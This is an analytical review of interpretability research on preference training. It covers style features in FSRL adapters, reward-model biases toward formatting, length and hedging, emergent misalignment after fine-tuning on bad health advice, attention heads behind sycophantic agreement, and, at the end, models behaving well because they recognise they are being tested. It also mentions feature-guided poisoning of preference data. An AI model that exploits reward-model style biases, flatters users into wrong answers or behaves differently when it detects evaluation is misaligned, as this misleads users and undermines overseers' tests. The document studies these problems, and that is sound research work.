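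Counting every mistake equally is also questionable when the adapter uses some features much more than others. In three sample responses from the 2B adapter, the same features received the largest edits each time, and the top one was labeled "Legal proceedings and evidence terms". Ferrao and colleagues interpret these features as a formatting mask that the adapter applies whatever the prompt. They may be right, although the top feature's label refers to law rather than formatting. Whether this feature is classified as style could affect the result more than how a thousand rarely edited features are classified.

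Labels also describe where a feature is active rather than what it does. *Control Reinforcement Learning* addresses this limitation by training a policy to choose which features to steer at each token. The limitation is greater in FSRL because the labels apply only to the adapter's output. The adapter's input is the whole activation, which it processes through roughly 150 million unlabeled weights of its own in the 2B model. An adapter could detect a factual error in the activation and respond by changing a punctuation feature. The ablation would then show dependence on style, even though the punctuation change depended on factual accuracy.

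### The missing comparison with random groups

Ferrao and colleagues compare their results with the hypothesis that all features contribute equally, which would make the loss rise in proportion to the number removed. This hypothesis is false from the start because features are used unevenly. Any two large groups of features would probably differ in their effect per feature, since one would happen to contain more of the heavily edited features. The informative comparison is with random groups of the same size and similar usage, which the paper does not include.

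An earlier version of the paper may accidentally contain such a comparison. Its adapters for the 2B model used a different SAE for the same layer. Ferrao and colleagues later discovered that this SAE had no published feature labels and switched to one that did. The labels in the earlier analysis therefore presumably belonged to another SAE, most likely the one they use now, since the old group sizes of 15,391 and 11,143 exactly reproduce the new ratio of 36.78. Unless the two SAEs happened to number their features alike, the early "style" and "alignment" groups were close to random.

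Under that reading, the early results show how much the ratio can vary between random groups. One adapter, which could only raise features, had a loss of 2.71, which rose to 3.17 without alignment edits, 3.50 without style edits and 4.65 without both. The per-feature ratio is 1.2, or 1.0 when averaged over the two orders of removal, which is what random groups should give. But the other early adapter, which used the soft threshold, had a ratio of over four. If random groups can differ by a factor of four, the ratio of about 5 in the 9B model is not strong evidence of a real difference between style and alignment features. The ratio of 37 in the 2B model is still far outside that range, even allowing for its small denominator.

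All this is an inference from the paper's account of the mistake. Running the current ablation on a few hundred random groups would test it directly and take little compute.

### Training again without the style features

The second main experiment trains a new adapter that can't edit style features at any point. The ablation removes edits after training, when the rest of the policy can't adapt, so it shows what the finished policy depends on. Blocking style edits during training shows whether the adapter can learn to reduce the preference loss some other way.

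| | 2B | 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss with the full adapter | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Style edits removed after training | 5.12 | 3.21 |
| New adapter trained without style features | 3.90 | 2.62 |
| Share of the gain kept after removal | 42% | 79% |
| Share of the gain reached by the new adapter | 70% | 96% |

The last two rows are again recalculations. For the 9B model, the new adapter does almost as well as the old one. Preference optimisation there uses formatting features when they are available but barely depends on them, or at least on the ones the classifier found. The classifier missed two thirds of the hand-labelled style features, so the new adapter may have moved to style features that weren't blocked. In the 2B model, the new adapter loses 30% of the gain, so the blocked features were harder to replace.

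The effects on other tests were mixed. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common falsehoods, rose from 56.10 to 60.13 for the 2B model and by only 0.8% for the 9B model. Accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems fell from 7.05% to 1.97% for the 2B model but rose from 0.00% to 18.57% for the 9B model.

Ferrao and colleagues attribute this to how central style features are to each model. They found that, across three benchmarks, style features made up 46–53% of total feature activation in the 2B model and 16–21% in the 9B model. They argue that style features in the smaller model are entangled with everything else, so blocking them forces the adapter to make cruder edits that disrupt long calculations. In the larger model, they argue, style features are auxiliary, and editing them mainly adds noise.

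The measurement depends on the same classifier, which found 73% of the hand-labelled style features in the 2B sample and 34% in the 9B sample. Correcting the average shares for missed and misplaced features, assuming they are all equally active, gives roughly 64% for the 2B model and 45% for the 9B model. Labelling errors could therefore explain most of the contrast between a central and an auxiliary role.

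The GSM8K scores are a weak basis for the explanation. The untuned 2B model scored 53.45%, so the drop from 7.05% to 1.97% is between two models that had both lost most of that accuracy. The rise on TruthfulQA is more interesting, because we would expect such a result if editing for formatting had interfered with accuracy. The rise is about 1.7 standard errors if the two runs are treated as independent and have similar uncertainty, so the comparison would be worth repeating with new training runs.

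### Low loss and unreadable text

The full adapters produce text that few people would prefer. When asked for actors who started on Broadway, the 2B model with its adapter ran words together without spaces, scattered bold markers through the text, switched into other scripts and listed people who do not seem to exist. On AlpacaEval, where a language model compares responses with those of a reference model, the two models with their adapters had win rates of 0.98% and 0.20%.

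This is an example of a weakness of preference losses on fixed text, where both responses can become much less likely without changing the loss. The adapter cut the loss from 6.99 to 2.58 but lost the ability to write anything like the chosen responses. The style ablation therefore shows what the loss depends on, but it can't show what makes the policy's own writing better, because that writing got worse.

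Ferrao and colleagues defend FSRL as a diagnostic tool meant to expose what the preference objective rewards. They regard the garbled output as a symptom of the adapter pushing on formatting until the formatting broke. Samples from the adapters trained without style features offer some support, because the spaces returned and the text was mostly grammatical.

The spaces came back, but substance did not come with them. The retrained 2B adapter described the naming of US states as "The genesis of American state appellations", where the untuned model had written of the origins of US state names. It also credited Barbra Streisand with seven Tony awards, although she has never won a competitive one. When it could not use the features classified as formatting, the adapter seems to have learned ornate wording instead, which is still style in the everyday sense.

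The diagnostic argument defends the method only if the pressure that FSRL reveals comes from the preference data rather than from the adapter. There are reasons to doubt that it does. *DSPA* (Wedgwood, Muhamed and colleagues) steers SAE features in the same two sizes of Gemma 2 and stays competitive on AlpacaEval, so editing features doesn't have to ruin the text. SimPO, unlike RLHF, has no penalty for moving away from the starting model, and FSRL adds only a penalty on the size of the edits. *Constrain Alignment with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) instead builds constraints on SAE features into preference training to keep it stable. Training an FSRL adapter with such a constraint would show whether the reliance on formatting remains when the text has to stay readable.

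On the 2B model, the earlier soft-threshold adapter reached a loss of 2.60, practically the same as the final adapter's 2.58, but scored 44.05% on GSM8K where the final adapter scored 7.05%. The earlier adapter kept most of the model's arithmetic ability, and the final one did not. Both were trained on the same preference data but differ in their dictionary and in whether features can go below zero, so at least some of what an FSRL adapter does reflects its design.

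### From the adapter to a fully tuned model

Nobody deploys FSRL adapters, so the result matters mainly for what it implies about models trained in the ordinary way, with all their weights free to change. Ferrao and colleagues offer a mathematical argument for the connection. As long as the set of edited features stays the same, the adapter's effect on the activation is a linear map plus a constant:

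x′ = (I + A) · x + c, with A = W_dec · M · W_a

where I is the identity matrix and M is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each edited feature and a 0 for each of the others. A later weight matrix W that receives x′ in place of x computes W · x′ = (W + WA) · x + W · c, so editing the activation is equivalent to adding WA to the weights. The rank of WA, meaning the number of independent directions it acts on, is at most the number of edited features. This has the form of LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that adds low-rank matrices to a model's weights. Earlier work proved that LoRA with enough rank can turn one model into another, and they conclude that FSRL inherits this guarantee.

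That conclusion doesn't follow. Their argument shows that every FSRL edit corresponds to some LoRA update, but for FSRL to be as powerful as LoRA, every necessary LoRA update would also have to correspond to some FSRL edit. An adapter that never edited anything would also correspond to a LoRA update, yet it couldn't change the model. LoRA can update each weight matrix separately, whereas FSRL makes one edit at layer 12 that all the later matrices share. The proof also assumes a network without residual connections, although FSRL acts on the residual stream. Ferrao and colleagues acknowledge that an adapter at a single layer can't distinguish different earlier computations that lead to the same activation.

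The benchmarks suggest that the adapter and full training can produce quite different policies. The 9B model scored 77.78% on GSM8K after full SimPO training but zero with the adapter. Full training must have changed the model differently, since it satisfied the preference objective without destroying the model's ability to do math. The two methods' scores are closer in the 2B model. An earlier version of the paper reports that full training reduced that model's GSM8K score from 53.45% to 4.40%, near the final adapter's 7.05%, although the two policies could be failing for different reasons.

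An FSRL ablation shows which existing features at one layer can lower the preference loss while the rest of the model is frozen. This helps identify which patterns in the data are easy to exploit. If adjusting formatting features alone produces most of the improvement in a small model, then formatting must be correlated with the chosen responses strongly enough for an optimiser to find the correlation, and full training could have used it too.

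The same tools could test whether full training also relies on style. The fully trained SimPO models already exist, so one could encode their activations at layer 12 with the same SAE, restore the untuned model's values for the style features only, and measure both the preference loss and the quality of the text. A large rise in the loss would show that the fully tuned model also depends on its changes to those features. If the loss barely changed, the adapter's reliance on style would look more like a consequence of confining preference training to one layer's dictionary.

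## Do other preference-trained models and reward models also rely on style?

In the smaller of the two Gemma models that Ferrao and colleagues studied, undoing the changes that preference training made to formatting features removed most of the gain from that training. This dependence on style could have three sources. The preference data could favor style, if whoever compared the responses tended to choose the better-presented one. A reward model could add to this by scoring presentation higher than its training data justify. The policy could also learn style because changing style is the easiest way to lower its loss. Ferrao and colleagues trained on pairs that a reward model had scored, so their experiment cannot separate these sources. Other experiments come closer to separating them, although most had a different aim.

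### Style in the preference pairs

DSPA, a method for steering a model with preference data, involves no preference training. Wedgwood and colleagues start from a model with only supervised fine-tuning, run it on preference pairs, and record which SAE features are active more often in chosen responses than in rejected ones. An SAE at an early layer describes the prompt, and another at a late layer describes the response. The density ρ_j(y) is the fraction of tokens in response y on which feature j is active. The result is a large table A, with a row for each prompt feature i and a column for each response feature j:

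A_ij = average over all pairs of g_i(x) · [ρ_j(y⁺) − ρ_j(y⁻)]

Here y⁺ is the chosen response and y⁻ the rejected one. The gate g_i(x) is 1 if prompt feature i has an unusually high density in the prompt x, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the gate for a coding feature is 1 for two of four prompts, and in both of those pairs an apology feature is active on 1% of the chosen response's tokens and 5% of the rejected one's. The entry is (−0.04 − 0.04 + 0 + 0)/4 = −0.02. It is negative because the chosen answers to coding questions contain less apologetic text than the rejected ones.

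For a new prompt, DSPA takes the 32 prompt features with the highest density, adds up their rows, and selects the 16 response features with the lowest totals. While the model writes, if any of these 16 features are active on the current token, DSPA reduces each of them by a fifth of the strongest activation on that token, but never below zero.

This raised the 9B model's score on MT-Bench, a set of conversations that GPT-4o graded, from 4.39 to 5.02, about as much as DPO did. It lowered the model's AlpacaEval score from 21.12 to 20.00. Lowering the same set of features for every prompt made both scores worse in all three models tested, so it matters that the changes depend on the prompt.

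Wedgwood and colleagues added up each column of the 9B model's table to see which features DSPA usually selects. They took the 50 features most associated with rejected responses and the 50 most associated with chosen ones, and had gpt-5-mini sort them into four categories.

| Category | Rejected side | Chosen side | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourse (managing the conversation) | 34 | 28 | 15 |
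| Grammatical words | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| Content | 5 | 7 | 18 |
| Structure | 1 | 5 | 6 |

The features on the rejected side had labels such as filler phrases, polite openings and first-person views. Labels on the chosen side included clarifying phrases and affirmative openings. Wedgwood and colleagues conclude that preference directions consist mostly of discourse and style markers, and that formatting such as lists or code plays little role. They contrast this with the reliance on formatting that Ferrao and colleagues found.

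The two results agree that features about the subject matter play a small part, and they disagree less about formatting than they appear to. Ferrao and colleagues counted markers of formal and informal tone as style, so their style group would have included some of the discourse features. They also measured the effect on a loss, while the table only counts features, and a single list feature could matter more than ten features for filler phrases. They edited layer 12, whereas the table describes layer 39, which is close to the output. Structural features also aren't clearly rarer than usual. The chosen side has five and the random sample has six, and a difference as large as one against six would arise by chance about one time in nine.

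The count for content is low partly because of the averaging. Suppose a chemistry feature appears in only 1% of pairs, and in those pairs it is 5 percentage points denser in the chosen response. It adds 0.05 points to the average. A filler feature that differs by 0.5 points in every pair adds ten times as much. Wedgwood and colleagues expect this effect and say that the table favours frequent, reusable signals over content specific to a prompt. A fairer baseline would be random features that are active as often as the selected ones.

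The labels are also uncertain because nobody checked them systematically by hand. Feature 10776 is the only selected feature whose label, about illegal or harmful activities, directly concerns safety. Wedgwood and colleagues adapted their SAE from a public one, where feature 10776 is labelled as being about hedging and clarification. If that description still fits, feature 10776 is another discourse feature, and none of the selected features directly concerns safety.

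Goodfire, an interpretability company, has built a tool that handles the averaging better. It runs a base model on the chosen and rejected responses of a DPO dataset before any preference training. It then groups prompts by topic and features by similarity, and compares chosen with rejected responses separately for each combination of prompt group and feature group, so chemistry prompts, for example, get their own comparison. To filter out noise, the tool splits the data in half and marks whether each difference has the same sign in both halves.

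Both methods show that chosen and rejected responses differ in style, but they don't show that raters preferred the style itself, since better answers may also use more lists. The ratings in UltraFeedback, the main dataset for DSPA, come from AI models rather than people. Wedgwood and colleagues also built tables from 1,000 pairs each of PRISM and LMSYS Chatbot Arena, which contain human preferences, and steering with these tables improved MT-Bench scores by similar amounts. They compared only the scores, not the kinds of features selected, so the comparison doesn't show whether people's choices favour the same discourse markers.

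### Intervening on a single number

A reward model is easier to experiment on than a policy, because its output is one number for a finished response. Typically that number is

r = w · h + b

where h is the activation at the last token after the final layer, and w is a fixed vector, the reward head. The response needs no sampling, and its length does not enter the score as a sum of log-probabilities. Every preference pair also supplies the two inputs that patching needs, and the effect is simply the change in r.

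*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents a software library for such experiments. Since h is the sum of everything the layers have added to the residual stream, the reward is a sum of contributions, one per component, each equal to the dot product of w with that component's output. Nadaf compared these contributions with patching effects for the 64 attention and MLP blocks in each of two reward models, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B and ArmoRM. The two measures ranked the blocks differently, with an average rank correlation of −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM, where 1 would mean the same order. On one helpfulness pair in Skywork, the last MLP had the largest contribution, 5.60, but almost no patching effect, while patching the first MLP changed the reward by 30.31.

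Nadaf explains the gap by redundancy, with other paths compensating for a late MLP. That can't be right for the last MLP, because only a normalisation step and the reward head follow it. If 5.60 is the difference between its contributions to the two responses, swapping its output at the last token should change the reward by roughly that much. Perhaps the 5.60 is mostly a contribution that both responses share, or perhaps the swap missed the last token because the responses differ in length. The effect of 30.31 is also suspicious, because it is nearly five times the average reward difference between chosen and rejected helpfulness responses. The tokens of the two responses don't line up, so copying an early layer's activations can disrupt the model's computation. Each correlation also comes from a single pair, as Nadaf acknowledges.

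The library's evidence on style is weaker still. Its tests suggest that Skywork penalises formatting and ArmoRM rewards it, but they use only two pairs of responses. A test on three pairs suggests that Skywork penalises length. Nadaf also added a direction for verbosity to Skywork's activations, and the reward rose. It rose with directions for confidence and hedging too, which are near opposites, so the directions probably share a component unrelated to their names. For every direction, the slope of the reward is between 2.8 and 3 times the direction's cosine similarity with w. Adding each direction just before the reward head would produce the same pattern, so the experiment reveals little beyond each direction's dot product with w. Nadaf lists an SAE analysis of the reward as future work.

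Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, avoid the mismatch between contributions and interventions by changing the design of the reward model. Their model, SARM, stops halfway through the network, encodes the last token's activation with an SAE, and computes the reward as a weighted sum of the features:

r = Σ_i w_i · z_i

Here z_i is the activation of feature i and w_i is its learned weight. No layer comes after the features, so ablating one changes the reward by exactly −w_i · z_i. When Zhang and colleagues multiplied the weight of a safety feature by a constant, rewards for the preferred responses to safety questions rose and other rewards barely changed. A response without the feature necessarily keeps its reward, so this result is informative because it shows that the feature was active mostly in the preferred responses to safety questions.

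They didn't run this test on style, but one of their examples is relevant. A feature labeled "Ethical considerations" has a positive weight, and one of the passages that activate it is a stock polite closing that offers to answer any other questions the user may have. The reward for "ethics" could therefore partly be a reward for ending politely, and editing the weight can't separate the two because both pass through the same feature.

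### Web addresses and thank-yous

An SAE study of a 7-billion-parameter reward model, trained on part of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, shows that rewarded features can be superficial. The researcher used attribution patching to select 300 of 32,000 features, then ablated them one at a time. Ablating a feature for "I don't know" raised the reward of one chosen response from 4.79 to 6.02. Several features for parts of web addresses lowered the reward, and answers with made-up addresses scored below an irrelevant fact about Paris. Other features raised it. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer increased its reward, as did conceding that the user was right.

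The researcher tested these features by editing both the text and the activations, and the results agreed only partly. Ablating four thank-you features removed much of the bonus for the added phrases, but ablating the five strongest address features did not close the gap between responses with and without an address.

One reader asked what the SAE had contributed, since anyone can notice that many high-scoring answers say "thank you" and add the phrase to another answer to see what happens. The researcher replied that a text edit changes several things at once, and that the features show which other rewarded properties changed. For example, shortening an answer may also remove the punctuation at the end of a sentence. This is a reasonable argument for using features alongside text edits, but not for using them alone.

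Another reader counted phrases in the training pairs and found that the penalty could have come from the data, based on the counts for web addresses, although many individual pairs went against it. The same reader suspected that the invented prompts were too unlike real responses to show how the reward model normally judges, and the researcher agreed that this probably explained the thank-you result. The search for features had also covered only the 2,000 pairs with the largest reward differences, where strong and simple cues are more likely to stand out.

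### Changing the text instead

Text-level tests compare the rewards of minimally edited pairs and need no dictionary or labels. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, did this for formatting and then looked for the features responsible. They had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 responses in Markdown, the markup that produces headings, lists and bold text, and then copy each one without the markup. For each pair, the effect of formatting on the reward r is

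Δ(x) = r(x, y_markdown) − r(x, y_plain)

They ranked SAE features by how strongly and consistently their activations differed between the versions, and set the top ten to zero. On the hard part of RM-Bench, where style favors the wrong answer, the accuracy of six reward models rose by an average of 7.3 points, while their overall performance stayed about the same.

Most of the features were in layers 1 to 3, although the search covered only layers 0 to 9. These early features probably detect the markup itself, so ablating them is similar to deleting the asterisks from the input. The result is good evidence that these reward models depend on the markup. The size of the effect is less certain, because SteerRM drops the reconstruction error, and reconstruction alone changed rewards by 0.65 to 1.14 at these layers.

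One of the six is a version of the Skywork model that seemed to penalise formatting in Nadaf's test. Removing formatting features helped it on cases where the wrong answer was better presented, which suggests that it usually rewards formatting. This is better evidence than Nadaf's result because it comes from a whole benchmark rather than two pairs.

Some reward models favor long answers, and others favor short ones. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested this in *One Bias After Another* with school mathematics problems, where a correct answer can be short or long. For each problem, they generated a concise correct answer, a wrong answer of about the same length, and a correct answer nearly three times as long. A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer is short or long. An older model based on DeBERTa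 preferred the correct answer more often when it was long. Several newer models preferred it less often when it was long, and sometimes chose the concise wrong answer instead. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected.

They also tested tone by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to answers. All five reward models scored a direct wrong answer higher than a hedged wrong one. When the correct answer contained the hedge, accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. This is consistent with the findings on features for "I don't know" and for filler phrases, since reward models or raters also seem to give lower scores to those phrases.

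Fein and colleagues could reduce the length and hedging biases by removing one direction from the final activation. For a direction p of length 1, the new reward is

r′ = r − (w · p)(p · h)

This is the same as removing p from the reward head w and leaving the rest of the network unchanged. It shows that the head's output depends on a direction related to length or hedging, but not which earlier features produce that direction. The method did not work well for flattery or for a preference for the writing style of particular language models, so a small set of features may not explain every style effect.

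Editing text without changing its content is hard. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), a language model scored 9.38 out of 10 for quality when asked directly to add a property to a response, but only 7.97 when asked to remove one. *DynaCF* (2026) shortens responses or makes their tone more neutral, and rejects edits that share too few words with the original. It applies stricter limits to mathematics and code, where a small edit can make a correct answer wrong.

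Combining text edits with feature interventions gives more information than either does alone. Suppose the Markdown version of a response gets a reward of 5.0 and the plain version gets 4.0. If ablating the formatting features lowers the Markdown version to 4.3 and leaves the plain version at 4.0, those features account for 0.7 of the one-point difference, and something else accounts for the remaining 0.3. But if ablation also lowers the plain version by 0.7, the features affect the reward but don't explain the effect of formatting.

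### Policies trained on a known reward

Researchers can find out what the policy adds by training it on a reward whose rule they know. Marks, Abdullah and colleagues did this in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (2024), before most of the reward-model studies. They trained three small models to write positive continuations of film reviews, with a reward computed from a published list of word sentiment scores. GPT-4 then picked SAE features whose descriptions fitted the task, and the researchers ablated them.

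| Model | Average reward before ablation | After ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 2.07 | 1.96 |
| Pythia-160M | 1.95 | 1.69 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 1.43 | 1.43 |

The drops are 5%, 13% and zero. The ablated features were also two to five times as active as the average feature, so removing equally active features unrelated to sentiment might have caused similar drops. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about which features the policies used, but its design is useful because a rule that scores only words does not favor headings or polite openings. If a policy trained on such a rule began to depend on either, the cause would be in the policy or its training method.

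### Which experiment isolates which source

| Possible source | What to hold fixed | Closest experiment | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference data | The model, before any preference training | Goodfire's comparison of chosen and rejected responses, and the DSPA table by Wedgwood and colleagues | Whether raters chose responses for their style |
| Reward model | The content of the response | Markdown pairs by Sun and colleagues, and concise and long answers by Fein and colleagues | Whether the bias came from the data or from training |
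| Policy | A reward with a known rule | Film reviews by Marks and colleagues | Whether human preferences would have the same effect |

*BiasReducer* (2026) includes a benchmark that compares reward models with human raters. It uses pairs of real responses where one is at least 1.3 times as long as the other and has at least as much formatting, and where a person preferred the shorter one. A reward model that favours the longer response is relying on style, or on something correlated with it, where that person did not. But selecting these pairs also selects for careless ratings. If a rater picked a poor short answer by mistake, the benchmark would count an accurate reward model's disagreement as bias.

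To test whether the data caused a reward model's bias, researchers have to change the data. *SAFER* (2025) uses a reward model's safety-related SAE features to guide the poisoning and cleaning of preference datasets. A similar experiment on style could remove the pairs whose formatting features differ most, train a second reward model on the remaining pairs, and repeat the Markdown test on both models. If formatting had the same effect on both, the removed pairs were not the main source of that effect.

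Some reward models penalise long answers, which limits how far the Gemma result generalises. Ranking the same responses with one of these models could train a policy to give brief answers, whereas the older DeBERTa model would have trained it to give wordy ones. Training the Gemma adapters on another reward model's scores could therefore have produced a different set of important features.

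## Can single features explain a behaviour that training produced?

The style ablation in Gemma switched off the adapter's edits to thousands of features at once. That is reasonable for something as broad as formatting, but other trained behaviours look narrow enough that a few features, or even one, might produce them. A feature that explains such a behaviour should be sufficient and necessary for it, and training should have changed the feature or the way later layers use it. The studies below each meet some of these conditions. They cover harmful responses after narrow fine-tuning, agreement with a user's mistakes, and good conduct that depends on the model recognising that it is being tested.

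### Bad health advice and broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad response can make it misbehave on unrelated prompts too, an effect Betley and colleagues (2025) called emergent misalignment. Dupre la Tour and Mossing studied such a model at OpenAI in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (2025). The model was fine-tuned on inaccurate health information rather than pairs of chosen and rejected responses, so the result concerns the method and the behaviour, not preference optimisation.

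In OpenAI's earlier approach, researchers compared the model's activations before and after fine-tuning and shortlisted the features that differed most. The team's SAEs typically have two million features, so steering with all of them would take too much compute. The researchers then steered with each shortlisted feature, sampled many responses, and had a language model grade them. The features that changed most may not cause the misbehaviour, so the shortlist can miss those that do. The approach also requires a second, well-behaved model for comparison.

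Latent attribution replaces the first step and needs only the misbehaving model. Dupre la Tour and Mossing chose prompts that this model sometimes answered well and sometimes badly, and sampled 35 pairs of responses, one bad and one good for the same prompt. For each feature i and each token t of the prompt, they estimated how much the loss on a response would rise if the activation along the feature's direction d_i went back to its average:

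δ_(i,t) = −(g_t · d_i) · ((a_t − ā) · d_i)

Here a_t is the activation at that token, ā is the average activation over many prompts, and g_t is the gradient of the loss with respect to a_t. This is attribution patching with mean ablation. For each pair, they averaged the score over the tokens of the prompt and subtracted the good response's score from the bad one's. They then averaged these differences over the pairs and kept the 100 features with the largest average difference.

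Two invented features show why the subtraction matters:

| | Hostility | Medical terms |
|---|---|---|
| Distance above average, (a − ā) · d | 2 | 6 |
| Slope g · d for the bad response | −0.3 | −0.05 |
| Slope g · d for the good response | +0.1 | −0.05 |
| Score for the bad response | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Score for the good response | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| Difference | 0.8 | 0 |

Setting the hostility feature to its average would lower the log-probability of the bad response by about 0.6 and raise that of the good response by about 0.2. The medical feature is much further above its average, so a comparison of activations might well rank it first. But it raises both log-probabilities equally, so it has no effect on the difference between them.

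The two responses follow the same prompt and the score covers only the prompt's tokens, so the activations are identical in both calculations and only the gradients differ. The method therefore finds features that are already present when the model starts to answer and that shift it towards the bad response. A feature that becomes active only after the model has begun writing gets no score. The formula also does not use the SAE's encoder. It uses the whole activation's component along d_i, so a feature that is off can score highly if its direction overlaps with that of another feature.

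In a steering test separate from the ranking, Dupre la Tour and Mossing subtracted each feature in the misaligned model and added it in an aligned one. GPT-5 graded the new responses. The top 100 features by attribution included more that could move the models in either direction than the top 100 by activation difference, and their average effect was larger. Many of the effects were outside the typical range for random features.

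They repeated the comparison, this time with 148 pairs, on a model that sometimes inappropriately endorsed a simulated user's beliefs, and attribution again produced the better shortlist. They expect attribution's advantage to grow after broader fine-tuning, which changes more features unrelated to the behaviour. Preference optimisation on a large, mixed dataset is presumably one example, though they did not test it.

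### The provocative feature

The same feature ranked first by attribution in both experiments. The words it promotes most include "outrage", "screaming", "unacceptable" and "evil", according to the logit lens, which compares the feature's direction with the vectors the model uses to score output tokens. Adding the feature to an aligned model raised misaligned responses by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, more than adding any other feature on either shortlist. The 53% must be in percentage points, since the aligned model showed no misaligned behaviour to begin with.

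This is strong evidence that one direction can trigger both kinds of bad response, but weaker evidence that it explains the fine-tuned model's behaviour. Both figures come from adding the feature to a different model, where it may be stronger than it ever is in the misaligned model. Measuring necessity would require the share of the misaligned model's bad responses that disappears when only this feature is removed, and they do not single out that figure. If suppressing the feature lowered the rate of bad responses from 40% to 30%, for example, three quarters of the misbehaviour would have some other source.

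GPT-5 described the steered responses it graded as incendiary and often violent in their rhetoric. A grader would rightly mark such text as misaligned, but the fine-tuning data contained a different failure: calm, plausible and false medical advice. The feature may supply the extreme tone of some bad responses and have little to do with the false ones. Grading extreme tone and false advice separately would settle this.

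The label "provocative" comes mostly from the feature's effects on the output. GPT-5 described the passages that activate it as long political arguments.

A simpler search would have picked the features with the steepest gradients. These features could produce a bad response if someone turned them up. Attribution multiplies the gradient by the feature's departure from its average, so it favours features that were present when the model produced the response. For the same reason, Dupre la Tour and Mossing recommend using responses that the model wrote itself. This limits the use of preference data, because the chosen and rejected responses often come from other models.

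### Agreeing with a wrong answer

Sycophantic agreement is a model's tendency to abandon a correct answer because the user has stated a wrong one. *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) traces it through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by patching attention heads. Each attention block in this model contains 32 heads, which work in parallel. Unlike an SAE feature, a head is part of the architecture, so finding it doesn't require training a dictionary, and it usually has several functions.

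The experiments used four-choice science questions. A plain prompt gave only the question, while a deceptive prompt added a sentence such as "I believe the answer is (B)", naming a wrong choice. Of the questions the model reliably answered correctly on its own, the experiments used the 32.8% where naming at least one of the three wrong choices made the model change its answer.

Copying activations from the plain run into the deceptive run shows which heads can restore the right answer, but these include every head that helps to produce an answer of any kind. Chen and colleagues therefore added a control prompt that contains no opinion and swaps the letters of the correct choice and a wrong one. The model's answer changes from D to B here as well, but now B is right. Heads that matter in both experiments retrieve answers, so the heads that handle the opinion are those that matter only in the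 deceptive run.

The two groups differed in depth. In the control, patching the residual stream at the last token had no effect before layer 17 and a large effect from there on. In the deceptive run, the effect began to rise around layer 12, so the opinion had reached the last token several layers before the model selected an answer. Patching the four strongest early heads reduced the rate of sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5%. The starting rate was 100% because the set contained only questions whose answers had flipped. Ablating a single early head raised accuracy on the deceptive prompts by up to 44 percentage points and lowered accuracy on the plain ones by at most 6 points.

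Chen and colleagues also tested what information these heads carry by moving a head's output from one trivia question to an unrelated one and measuring how much more likely the first question's wrong answer became. The effect was substantial for the late heads and about a fifth as large for the early heads. This difference suggests that the early heads pass on something like a pointer to the option the user named, which is meaningless in another prompt, and that the late heads look up the answer.

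Eight of the ten strongest early heads stayed the same when the questions were open-ended, when the user objected in a second turn, and when the user described the wrong answer without using any of its words. Only four stayed the same when the user just asked "Are you sure?". Other heads became important in that case, and several of them encode the original correct answer, apparently to suppress it. So even within factual questions, "sycophancy" covers at least two mechanisms, and an intervention on one could leave the other intact.

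The four-head result comes from the Llama model. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it showed the same division into early and late stages, but the opinion was spread over more heads.

### What instruction tuning changed

To test whether training installed this mechanism, Chen and colleagues repeated the patching on the base Llama-3.1-8B, using questions that worked for both models. The two models have the same architecture, so each head in one has an exact counterpart in the other.

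| | Early heads (opinion) | Late heads (answer) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared among each model's ten strongest | 7 | 9 |
| Correlation of effects, base with tuned | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Slope of tuned effects on base effects | 1.33 | 1.01 |
| Average effect of the top ten, base | 0.051 | about 0.12 |
| Average effect of the top ten, tuned | 0.116 | about 0.12 |

The model has 544 early heads, so two random lists of ten would share 0.18 heads on average. The actual lists share seven, so the base model already used mostly the same heads for this purpose. These heads' effects in the base model were a little under half as large as in the tuned model, but they should have been near zero if training had built the mechanism from nothing. The late heads barely changed, so tuning did not simply increase every head's effect. Chen and colleagues conclude that post-training amplified the components that carry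 an opinion and left answer retrieval unchanged.

The early row calls for caution because it uses the ten heads that were strongest in the tuned model, and heads chosen for a high score in one model tend to look weaker in another even if nothing has changed. But the other numbers in the table suggest that this selection doesn't fully explain the difference. In a simple regression, the slope divided by the correlation gives the ratio of the two spreads. For the early heads this is 1.33/0.68 = 1.96, so their effects vary about twice as much in the tuned model as in the base model. For the late heads the ratio is 1.05. The growth is visible across all the early heads, not just the selected ten.

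A more serious problem is that each effect is measured as a share of the model's own shift from the right answer to the wrong one. Suppose the opinion moves the logit difference by 8 in the base model and by 3.5 in the tuned model. A head with a share of 5.1% in the first and 11.6% in the second contributes about 0.41 both times. Its share has more than doubled only because other routes have weakened. The raw logit changes would distinguish this from a head that training had amplified.

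The prompts also differed somewhat. A base model has no convention for who "I" is, so both prompts used the bare assertion "The answer is (B)." instead of a user's belief, and the tuned model kept its chat format. The base model's heads therefore respond to a claim in the text rather than to a person. The mechanism may have originally taken the preceding text into account, which helps predict documents but becomes sycophancy in a conversation.

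With those reservations, the result fits *Feature Drift*, which found with SAEs that a tuned model mostly used old features in new ways. Like the earlier comparisons of base and chat models, this comparison can't isolate the effect of preference training. A natural next step is to look at which features the early heads write. A head's output can contain an opinion and several unrelated things, and decomposing it with an SAE could show whether one feature represents the opinion.

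### Suppressing the signs of a test

Developers test models for harmful behaviour before release, but the tests are less informative if a model behaves well partly because it recognises that it is being tested. This recognition, called evaluation awareness, can appear in what the model writes or only in its activations. Suppressing the relevant activations gives some idea of how the model would behave if it did not recognise the test.

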